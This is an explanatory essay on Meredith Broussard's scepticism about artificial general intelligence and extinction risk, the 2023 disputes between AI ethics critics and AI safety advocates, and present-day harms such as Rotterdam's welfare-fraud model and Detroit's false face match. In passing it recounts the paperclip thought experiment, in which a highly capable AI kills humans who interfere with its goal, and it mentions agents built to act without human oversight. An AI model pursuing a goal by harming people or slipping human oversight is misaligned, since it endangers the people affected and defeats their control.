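# Meredith Broussard on artificial general intelligence, extinction risk and present-day harm

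## Who Meredith Broussard is and why she calls general AI imaginary

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist, a professor at New York University and a critic of the claims people make for artificial intelligence. She studied computer science and English literature, worked as a software developer in the 1990s and left the industry for journalism around 2000. Her faculty profile, *Meredith Broussard*, lists jobs at AT&T Bell Labs, at the MIT Media Lab and as features editor of the Philadelphia Inquirer. MIT Press published both of her books, *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) and *More Than a Glitch* (2023), which covers race, gender and disability bias in technology. She testified before the AI task force of the US House Committee on Financial Services in October 2019 and October 2021.

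She also builds AI software. For her reporting on Philadelphia's public schools, she wrote Stacked Up, a program that helped her find out whether they had the books their pupils needed for the state's standardised tests. For the 2016 election she built Bailiwick, which combined several campaign-finance datasets into a database of about 94 million records that reporters could search for stories. Both programs presented data to reporters, who did the reporting and writing themselves.

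Her best-known idea is technochauvinism, a word she coined for the assumption that technological solutions are better than others. She argues instead for using the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book. One example from the Philadelphia project is that schools were spending heavily on classroom technology while poor districts could not afford the textbooks that contained many of the test answers. In *Investigating AI*, her University of Westminster doctoral thesis on her two books, Broussard (2025) counted 375 scholarly publications that use the word "technochauvinism".

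Broussard is most doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she usually calls "general AI". The term refers to AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in every field. They fear this would bring existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety researchers study how to keep very capable AI from causing catastrophe. Broussard belongs to the AI ethics community, which studies discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and other harms of systems already in use.

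### The argument of *Artificial Unintelligence*

Broussard makes the core of her case against general AI in a few paragraphs of the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, and she reprints them in the thesis. General AI, she writes, is the Hollywood version: the robot butler, the machine that might become sentient and take over the government, the Terminator. The AI that exists is narrow AI, which is "purely mathematical" and works surprisingly well on particular tasks. People confuse the two, partly because a name like "machine learning" suggests a sentient being inside the computer, and Broussard admits that the phrase still has this effect on her. There is no such being, only a computer that carries out commands and waits for the next one.

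Broussard (2019) explained the mathematics clearly to the House task force, using an example from the book. A company takes the records of 100,000 credit card customers, including a column that shows who has paid a bill late, and splits them into two groups of 50,000. It runs an algorithm on the first group to build a model that predicts late payment, applies the model to the second group, and compares the predictions with what those customers did. If the predictions are accurate enough, the company can use the model on new customers, but no step in this procedure makes the computer want anything.

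Broussard then explains how song recommendation works and reassures readers that the process is "procedural and unthreatening" and should not make anyone think that machines will rise up and take over the world. She is surely right about song recommendation, but she later relies too heavily on similar cases.

Her wording also hardened between the book and the second hearing. In the book, she says that computer scientists are almost always happy to discuss the hypothetical possibilities of general AI, which is how people talk about something remote. At the hearing, Broussard (2021) told the task force that there is no robot apocalypse or Singularity (the supposed moment when machine intelligence runs away from human control) coming, and that "we do not need to prepare" for AGI, because all of these things are imaginary. She also called any conversation about a robot apocalypse a deliberate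 distraction from present harms.

Calling AGI "imaginary" can mean that it does not exist or that nobody needs to prepare for it. The first was true in 2021, and few people would have disputed it. The second is a forecast, and it needs a reason to think that AGI is impossible or very far off. Broussard's reason is that AI is mathematics. Aggarwal (2019) went further in *Book Review*, a review of *Artificial Unintelligence* for the London School of Economics, writing that machines will "never actually be intelligent" if intelligence means being conscious or having common sense and an imagination. In the passages that Broussard reprints, she writes only about what exists and what is not coming "anytime soon".

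### The NotebookLM test

Generative AI was at an early stage when *Artificial Unintelligence* came out, so in the thesis Broussard tried a newer product. On 8 October 2024 she uploaded a PDF of the book to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents and that ran on the company's Gemini 1.5 model. She asked for thirteen summaries, one for the introduction and one for each of the twelve chapters. She expected the tool to do fairly well because it had the full text, and because the book was already, without her permission, in a dataset that developers commonly use to train AI systems.

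Broussard found NotebookLM's early summaries close to adequate, but then she noticed an error in how it summarized an example from chapter 1. In the example, kindergarteners count the pockets in their classroom once a week and get the total slightly wrong because they are only learning to count. She uses it to argue that every dataset has "kindergarten pocket data collectors" somewhere behind it. In NotebookLM's summary, the children were collecting pocket money.

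Broussard attributes the mistake to the way a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, which makes it drift toward what is common. On Google Trends, she found that people often search for "pocket money" and hardly ever for "pocket data". This is a rough check, since Google Trends measures searches, not a model's training data, but her explanation is plausible. The mistake also destroyed the point of the anecdote. The footnotes were worse, because most summaries came with links that seemed to lead to the supporting passage but took her to unrelated parts of the book.

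Other results were merely silly. When she asked the tool to criticise the summaries it had produced, it recommended less bold type. When she asked for a critique of the whole book, it treated the complete manuscript as a set of excerpts. She found the tool's prose flat and repetitive and concluded that such models "produce mediocrity, not excellence".

This is useful evidence about a commercial product in late 2024, and the false footnotes would matter to anyone who relied on them. But Broussard tried only one tool, once per chapter, and she was the only judge of how well it handled her own book. She admits that she naturally prefers her own summary because she wrote it. The test also bears on general AI in a way she does not discuss. The credit card model in her testimony only predicts late payment, whereas NotebookLM summarised a book its makers had not designed it for and then offered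 advice on style, in response to a sentence or two of plain English. The results were mediocre, but "narrow" is an odd word for a tool that can do many things.

The thesis's one direct statement on existential risk also comes from this exercise. NotebookLM's summary of the introduction ended with the hope that technology would enhance our lives and not threaten them. Broussard objects that the phrase is needlessly dramatic and doubts she ever used it. She adds that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology", and quotes the old passage about song recommendations as support. She offers no argument about the systems of 2025, although she remarks near the end of the thesis that AI is advancing rapidly.

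### General AI, GOFAI and the 1990s

*Artificial Unintelligence* supports its distinction with history. Broussard writes that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence, or GOFAI.

The remark about the name is a mistake. The philosopher John Haugeland coined "GOFAI" in 1985 for symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules in a form that people can read, and the computer reasons or searches its way through them. GOFAI is a method, while general AI is a goal that people can pursue by any method. The confusion is understandable, since some pioneers of symbolic AI did expect it to reach human-level intelligence, but many symbolic programs were never meant to. An expert system, for example, stores a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, which makes it GOFAI, but it works only within a narrow subject.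 Broussard's own Stacked Up, which counts textbooks, is a variation on an expert system.

The slip matters because it makes the failure of one method look like the failure of the goal. Rule-based systems disappointed people because, as Broussard explains well in the thesis, human knowledge is too complex to capture in simple rules. Machine learning does not require anyone to write the rules down, so that failure is weak evidence of how far machine learning can go.

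Her remark about the 1990s is better supported. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes an "AI winter" that ran through the 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers reoriented the field around probabilistic methods and big data. It is fair to say that the old ambition went out of fashion, but it later returned. DeepMind's founders set up their London laboratory in 2010 to pursue general intelligence, and OpenAI followed in 2015. OpenAI published a charter setting out its AGI mission in April 2018, the same month *Artificial Unintelligence* appeared. These efforts don't show that general AI is possible, but a reader who learned from the book that the field had given up would have been misinformed about what some well-funded researchers were doing.

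### What follows from "AI is math"

The premise that AI is mathematics is true. A language model does an enormous amount of arithmetic on numbers that engineers have adjusted by training. This rules out magic but few abilities, because describing what a system is made of does not establish what it can do. The software that lands an aircraft, for example, is also arithmetic.

Broussard's point that "AI is math" can be a reason for calm only about particular dangers, and the one she has in mind is nearly always the film version, in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. It can't be a reason for calm about AI in general, because the mortgage models she described to Congress are also math, and she wants regulators to control them because they turn away applicants of colour.

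People who worry about existential risk need not have that version in mind. The task force's chairman, Representative Bill Foster, told a different one at the start of the 2021 hearing, according to the record, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022). He repeated an old joke about an all-powerful AI that is ordered to maximise paperclip production and starts killing all the humans because they interfere with it. Foster used the joke to attack Facebook, whose AI, he said, had done something similar to political debate in pursuit of profit. Broussard, the first witness to speak after the opening statements, began by denying that a robot apocalypse was coming. But the machine in the joke is dangerous without feelings or a grudge, because it has a badly chosen goal and a great deal of capability. The observation about mathematics doesn't settle whether a computer could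 be that capable.

Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, makes a related complaint and cites Broussard's title as an example. The "AI effect" is the habit of deciding, each time a computer manages something that seemed to need intelligence, that the task never needed it. Krašovec, of the University of Ljubljana, traces the habit to people's experience of their own intelligence as inseparable from awareness. They see that a machine lacks awareness and conclude that it lacks intelligence, which does not follow. Krašovec defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions, based on sensing an environment, that are efficient in relation to it. This is rather generous, since a fairly simple trained program might qualify, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Broussard moves from "no sentience" to "unintelligent" to "unthreatening", and both steps need further argument.

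The book also makes a better argument. As Aggarwal reports it, mathematics works best on problems with well-defined parameters, and real social problems are too random and unpredictable for that. A program can park a car, but driving through a city is less predictable. Broussard had reason to think so, because in 2007 she rode in a self-driving car that, by her account, almost killed her in a Boeing parking lot. This argument does put a limit on what AI can do, but it is an empirical claim that events could prove wrong.

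### How narrow the systems of 2026 are

The linguist Emily Bender still defends a form of the narrow view. Bender (2026) argues that using the name AI for protein folding, chess, translation and chatbot conversation creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly, when separate, purpose-built systems do these tasks. That warning is fair for protein folding and chess engines. It applies less well to translation and conversation, because a single language model now does both, and also writes software and attempts mathematics.

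In 2019 Aggarwal noted, as a minor fault, that *Artificial Unintelligence* does not explicitly address transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. In hindsight this was a large omission, because general-purpose models depend on transfer learning, and it is a big part of why narrow and general AI have become so hard to tell apart.

The most dramatic evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long a computer needs to solve a basic kind of logic problem. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core algorithm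 with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. These results were new, so no model could have copied them from old data. A defender of Broussard can reply, with some force, that theorems are the best-defined problems there are, and that computers were always supposed to be good at well-defined problems.

The argument has less force against the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported a score of 2.5% for the best AI agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The agent still fell short on more than half the projects, so it is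 far from doing "essentially all cognitive tasks". But a system that can do two-fifths of such work seems too different from a program that predicts late credit card payments to put them in the same category.

The same models remain unreliable in ways that a comparably skilled person would not be. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. So Broussard is still right that AGI, on the definition given above, does not exist in December 2026, but her description of the AI that does exist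 is out of date.

She could reasonably reply that capability is different from both sentience and sound judgement about people. Proving a hard theorem is no evidence that a computer has experiences. Nor does it make the computer fit to decide who should get parole or a college place, which are among the decisions Aggarwal thinks the book warns about. Better technology may not improve such decisions. Broussard told the task force in 2019 that mortgage records in the United States carry the history of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. The more accurately a model predicts those records, the more closely it will reproduce the old pattern.

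All of this is a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. If anything, it is also a reason to prepare for AGI, since the paperclip machine in Foster's joke is a very capable system with terrible judgement.

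## How Broussard, Bender and Gebru answered the 2023 warnings of extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many other signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of their questions was whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace humans.

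The signatories cited a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The four did not welcome the citation, and replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought that hype about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

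The laboratories did not pause, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". More than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had kept it to one sentence because he thought a list of thirty proposals would dilute the message. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The statement was also easy to sign because it was so short that it committed a chief executive to nothing in particular. DAIR reissued its March reply the same day.

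### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, is about the language models of 2020 and mostly concerns harms that people were already experiencing. Training large models uses a great deal of energy and money, and the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit from them. Developers collect more training text from the web than anyone can document, and that text overrepresents people who have the time, access and safety to post online. Gebru still makes this last point in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), where she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male.

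The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. According to the paper, a language model strings words together based on how they tend to combine in its training text, without any reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning because they assume somebody is behind a fluent sentence, so they may trust false statements or absorb prejudices that nobody checked. The paper recommended weighing the costs before building a model and putting more effort into choosing and documenting the data.

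Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

None of this supports a fear of superintelligence. According to the paper, a language model is dangerous partly because it understands nothing, so the paper was an odd one to cite in a letter about machines that might outsmart us. The argument about meaning is now the most contested part, because the models have become much more capable. The points about energy and undocumented data don't depend on that argument.

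### What Broussard said

Broussard recommended the paper in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, a Markup interview of 17 June 2023. The reporter, Lam Thuy Vo, mentioned the extinction statement and asked Broussard what she thought of the hype around AI and the conversation it produces. Broussard replied that it was important to focus on the "real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". She gave several examples, including a Rotterdam algorithm that flagged recent immigrants as likely welfare cheats and soap dispensers that don't detect darker skin.

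She did not say whether AI could cause human extinction. Taken alone, her answer is about what people should discuss first, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 5% could have given the same answer.

Vo then said that "doomerism" leaves many people powerless, and asked what could be done about the harm AI already does. Broussard wanted more people to understand how computers work. She said many people who make technology like to portray it as mysterious and powerful, which is a form of gatekeeping and "a strategy for convincing people to spend more money on technology". People who feel they have no voice in a decision don't object to it. Her criticism is of the industry's habits in general, and it applies at least as well to a salesman promising miracles as to an executive warning of doom. She did not apply it to the people who had signed the statement.

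She called language models "nifty" and an impressive scientific achievement, and did not tell readers to be afraid of them. She thought everybody should learn about them and use them. She was willing to believe they were useful for something, though she did not yet know what.

Broussard's best-known contrast between the imaginary and the real comes from an April interview, Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, where she said that our narratives about AI should centre "not on what's imaginary, but what's real". She had just described a pleasant fantasy, a "glorious AI-driven future" in which computers do the boring work and humans never have to talk to each other, although the line is easy to read as an answer to the pause letter. She thinks that the utopia and the apocalypse are both Hollywood fantasies. Speaking about the present, she warned listeners the same month, in Marketplace's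 *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says* (2023), not to imagine "that all these Hollywood scenarios are actually happening".

Broussard made her firmest remarks of 2023 on 9 May, three weeks before the extinction statement, in a talk at Jesus College, Cambridge. According to the transcript, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Meredith Broussard, Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech* (2023), she told the audience that there is no robot takeover and "no existential risk that we need to be worried about right now". She said people should attend to present harms "instead of obsessing over imaginary problems in an imaginary future". The words "right now" allow for a later danger, but "imaginary future" suggests she thought it unlikely. The audience asked about policing, content moderation and training data, but not about extinction.

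Broussard's host, Gina Neff, asked her for one thing that would cut through the hype. Broussard answered that generative AI was not the reinvention of fire and would "change a couple of things a little bit". She compared ChatGPT to a souped-up version of the autocomplete in Gmail. This forecast matters more to her case than her remarks about Hollywood, because a technology with such small effects would not kill everyone. The forecast now looks wrong, given what AI systems did in mathematics and freelance work in 2026.

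### Three claims inside the distraction claim

People who call extinction a distraction are usually making three claims at once: that the danger is fictional, that the fiction draws limited attention and money away from real problems, and that it serves the companies selling AI. A person can accept some of these claims without the others. They might think that the danger is real and that Altman exploits it, or that it is fictional and harmless.

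Bender asserts all three. She and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American, which ran it in the February 2024 issue as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They call the danger "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they urge the public not to be fooled. In an earlier tweet about the extinction statement, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, Bender wrote that "AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

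Bender had not softened her position by May 2026, when she and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), to a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Bender complained that the discussion was about "something imagined, rather than something real". Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. As an example of the Senate taking existential risk seriously, Bender pointed out that one of its nine AI Insight Forums had dealt with the subject.

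Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected that talk of superintelligence attributes agency to a machine and draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. In debates about nuclear weapons, she said, everyone understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. DAIR's reply to the pause letter is based on the same idea. Yet the computer scientist David Krueger had told the senator that AI companies are trying to build systems that will act for long periods without human oversight, which is an accusation against the companies. Bender acknowledged that it sounded as if he was holding them accountable, and suspected that this was how such people had won Sanders over.

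In the reply she co-wrote in 2023, Gebru argued that the digital minds are imaginary, that fear of them pulls debate away from harms already under way, and that regulators should look at the companies that claim to be building them. Her colleague Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, made the bluntest accusation of commercial self-interest, telling Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker also said that such talk distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today".

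Broussard clearly considers the danger fictional, at least for now. Her strongest statement that talk of extinction crowds out present harms came before ChatGPT, in 2021, when she told Congress that any conversation about a robot apocalypse was a deliberate distraction. She did not repeat the charge to Undark, Marketplace or The Markup in 2023, although the phrase "instead of obsessing" in her Cambridge talk implies some trade-off. On who benefits, she told her Cambridge audience that people in technology intimidate others so that they won't ask too many questions, and that "you can make enormous profits that way". She was talking about algorithms in general, as she was in The Markup.

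She also explains the harm of imaginary dangers differently. Bender and Baker worry that regulators will spend their time on the wrong problem. Broussard worries that people who think AI is mysterious will feel powerless against it, and she told the Cambridge audience that this matters most when governments are writing rules. Her argument doesn't assume that attention is limited, so it is in some ways the better one. But belief in a danger doesn't always make people passive. The people who signed the pause letter, for example, were demanding a say, even if the letter had other faults.

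In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay first published in the New York Times and republished on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided participants in the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who talk about AI as a matter of national security. They put Broussard among the reformers, with Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil, and wrote that reformers push back hard against the doomsayers' focus on the distant future. This grouping fairly reflects her allies and priorities, but they quote nothing by her on extinction, and a reader could easily attribute Bender's views to her.

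Schneier and Sanders mostly side with the reformers and warn against letting apocalyptic predictions distract people from more immediate concerns, but they think our civilisation is "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time". Hendrycks said much the same in 2023, when he called it reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Concern about extinction may or may not crowd out attention to present harms, so anyone who claims that it does needs evidence about budgets, laws or news coverage.

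### Where the three disagree

Gebru explains the warnings through the history of the ideas behind them. In a 2024 article, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to overlapping ideologies that they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. They argue that these ideologies have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the hope of breeding superior humans became a hope of building something superior to humans. In their view, the people who promise a paradise run by AGI and the people who fear an AGI catastrophe belong to the same movement, and both treat AGI as the most important thing in the world. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which makes the systems possible to test.

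This history explains a good deal about why some wealthy people wanted to build AGI. It fits Hinton less well, since he spent decades on neural networks and began his public warnings in 2023. Knowing where the ambition to build AGI came from also doesn't tell us whether anyone will achieve it.

Bender objects first to the term "artificial intelligence", which, as she restated in January 2026, has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal because they needed one label for a varied set of problems that would appeal to funders and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. She also objects to the search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, because it encourages researchers to treat a huge dataset, or a long list of subtasks, as proof of generality. She doesn't object to asking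 whether a program works on data it hasn't seen, or whether one type of algorithm suits several tasks.

If the term "AI" refers to nothing, a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI" is hard to assess. But people can describe the worry without the term, as Krueger did when he spoke of autonomous agents. Bender answered on the podcast that such agents are text generators connected to other software, so the result is "random actions taken in the world". Random actions, however, would rarely produce work that a client would accept.

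Broussard keeps the term and uses the technology. She has built reporting tools, and she ran her own mammograms through an open-source cancer detector, which flagged the area of concern. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023), she rejects the "imagined endgame" in which we use AI for everything. She opposes facial recognition in policing outright, but she is very optimistic about algorithmic audits, in which people examine a system for bias and then try to fix it. Bender and Hanna liken chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, a comparison that suggests auditing them would be pointless.

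Broussard also traces the mystique to something more ordinary than an ideology, the way computer scientists are trained. Her example is only an anecdote. At Harvard she once asked a computer science professor to explain recursion, a technique in which a program calls itself, and he told her to pretend it was magic. She argued in Cambridge that students trained this way go to Silicon Valley and tell everyone else to trust them and not ask questions.

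### Who profits from the warnings

The commercial argument comes in several versions. One is that a company warning that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is, which may help sales. Another is that the company is diverting attention from plagiarism and water use. A third is that it wants regulation too expensive for small competitors to comply with. Schneier and Sanders suspected this third motive in 2023, but they also noted that large American companies had urged Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from its strictest rules, which is inconsistent with wanting regulation.

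The argument revived in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he mostly agreed, and four days later he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, replied that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else.

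The fullest answer from the AI safety side is the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He begins with people who have no AI product to sell. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

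Others gave up money. Coxon probably forfeited millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who signed the extinction statement while working at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million. Alexander is less careful when he reports Kokotajlo's forecast as about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Kokotajlo said 20%, with about 70% for some sort of catastrophe. Kokotajlo may have changed his mind, but the gap is a reason to check such numbers before repeating them.

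Alexander also argues that Amodei voiced his concerns too early for marketing to be a likely motive. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worrying in public about a race in which companies neglect safety.

I find it hard to see how the claim about motive survives this as a general account of who warns and why.

 

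Self-interest better explains the warnings of particular executives, since a slowdown that binds everyone benefits whoever is ahead. People without a product can have interests too. Maréchal complained that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and some of the people who warn about extinction make their living from such funding.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argued in 2025 that warnings of existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage the idea of an arms race with China and so help the companies they are supposed to restrain. This claim about effects is harder to dismiss than one about motives, because it can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who dismissed the extinction statement as "a form of bluffing", said that most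 of the people who signed it meant well.

But a warning can be good for business and also correct. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) say they think the bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us anyway. Broussard's remark about makers who sell mystery is compatible with that position, but her claim that there is nothing to worry about conflicts with it and has to rest on what the technology can do.

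## The present-day harms Broussard points to

Broussard (2023) argues in *More Than a Glitch* that racism, sexism and ableism in software are a different kind of problem from a glitch, which usually means a passing fault that a programmer can fix. She told Corbyn, in *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, that these problems are systemic and are "baked into" our technology because they are baked into society.

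One of Broussard's main examples is mortgage lending. Journalists found that approval algorithms were 40% to 80% more likely to turn down borrowers of colour than white ones. She says there is no better data to train the algorithms on, because of the history of redlining. She also told Undark that in college she learned to store gender in a database as one of two fixed values, which took up little of the computer's expensive memory. Schools, banks and insurers still run decades-old systems, so a new form may offer more gender options than the system behind it can store.

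"Systemic" can mean that a bias comes from society or that it is hard to remove, and Broussard's examples support the first meaning better. In Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023), she describes how a racist assumption about Black bodies entered the mathematics used for kidney transplants and disadvantaged Black patients for many years. American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021, and the transplant network then required one. The bias came from society, but people fixed it by changing an equation once they agreed the assumption was wrong.

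### Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and WIRED magazine obtained the model and published their findings in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how the model worked in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

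The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and command of Dutch. Some were caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on a person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists others, including the length of someone's last romantic relationship and whether they played sports.

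The city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023), each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The algorithm built 500 decision trees, which sort people using a series of up to nine questions, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees' results were added up and rescaled to give each person a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked all recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest each year. Some people only had to send in bank statements. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

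Broussard told The Markup that "all the algorithm did was identify recent immigrants" and that it was restricting their access to benefits. This claim can be checked against the reporters' tests. They made copies of the training data that differed in only one characteristic, ran them through the model and compared the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group when everybody was given poor Dutch as when everybody was given good Dutch. In the same kind of test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score.

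But age mattered most, with nearly three times the weight of the next variable, and younger people scored higher. The reporters also tested whole profiles, using a threshold that only a tenth of the people in the original data exceeded. When they applied the profile of a 28-year-old mother with money troubles, more than 28% exceeded it. When they applied that of an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who lived in shared housing in a migrant district, about 16% did. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scorers.

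So Broussard's summary is too narrow. The model did penalise many migrants, and Rotterdam later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But it also penalised the young, parents, women and people short of money, including many born in the Netherlands. The model selected people for officials to investigate and did not itself restrict anyone's benefits, though an investigation could still lead to someone losing money.

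It was also not very good at finding fraud. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. Random checks found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would mean about 31%. At that rate, the city would still investigate roughly two innocent people for every one who had broken a rule.

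Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the fraud labels. Those labels would not have settled the question anyway, because recorded fraud depends on where investigators looked. Some earlier cases came from anonymous tips, and others from campaigns that targeted a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

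Broussard's claim that better data doesn't exist is weaker for Rotterdam than for mortgages. Rotterdam also investigated some people at random, but it mixed those cases with the rest. Training the model on the random cases alone would have removed the skew in who came under suspicion, although it would have left fewer cases and whatever prejudice was in the caseworkers' notes. The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Using so few young adults to train a model that relied so heavily on age is closer to bad workmanship than to a deep fact about society.

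Later events support her thesis better. The city changed the model's set of variables four times, could not get rid of the bias, and suspended the model in 2021, nearly two years before the investigation appeared. It told the reporters that it was designing a replacement "without any appearance of bias", and conceded that the old model could never have been completely free of bias.

### Robert Williams and the false face match

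Broussard would prefer that police not use face recognition at all, partly because it leads to wrongful arrests. Robert Williams's arrest was the first of these to become public in the United States. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and kept him in a crowded, dirty cell for thirty hours, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifting suspect.

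A face-recognition search turns a face into a list of numbers and looks through a database for the photographs with the most similar lists. It can return a close match even when the culprit is not in the database, and the person it returns will look like the culprit. If police then put this person in a photo lineup, a witness may well pick him out because of that same resemblance, which would seem to confirm the search without adding independent evidence.

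Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that the detective misled a magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time.

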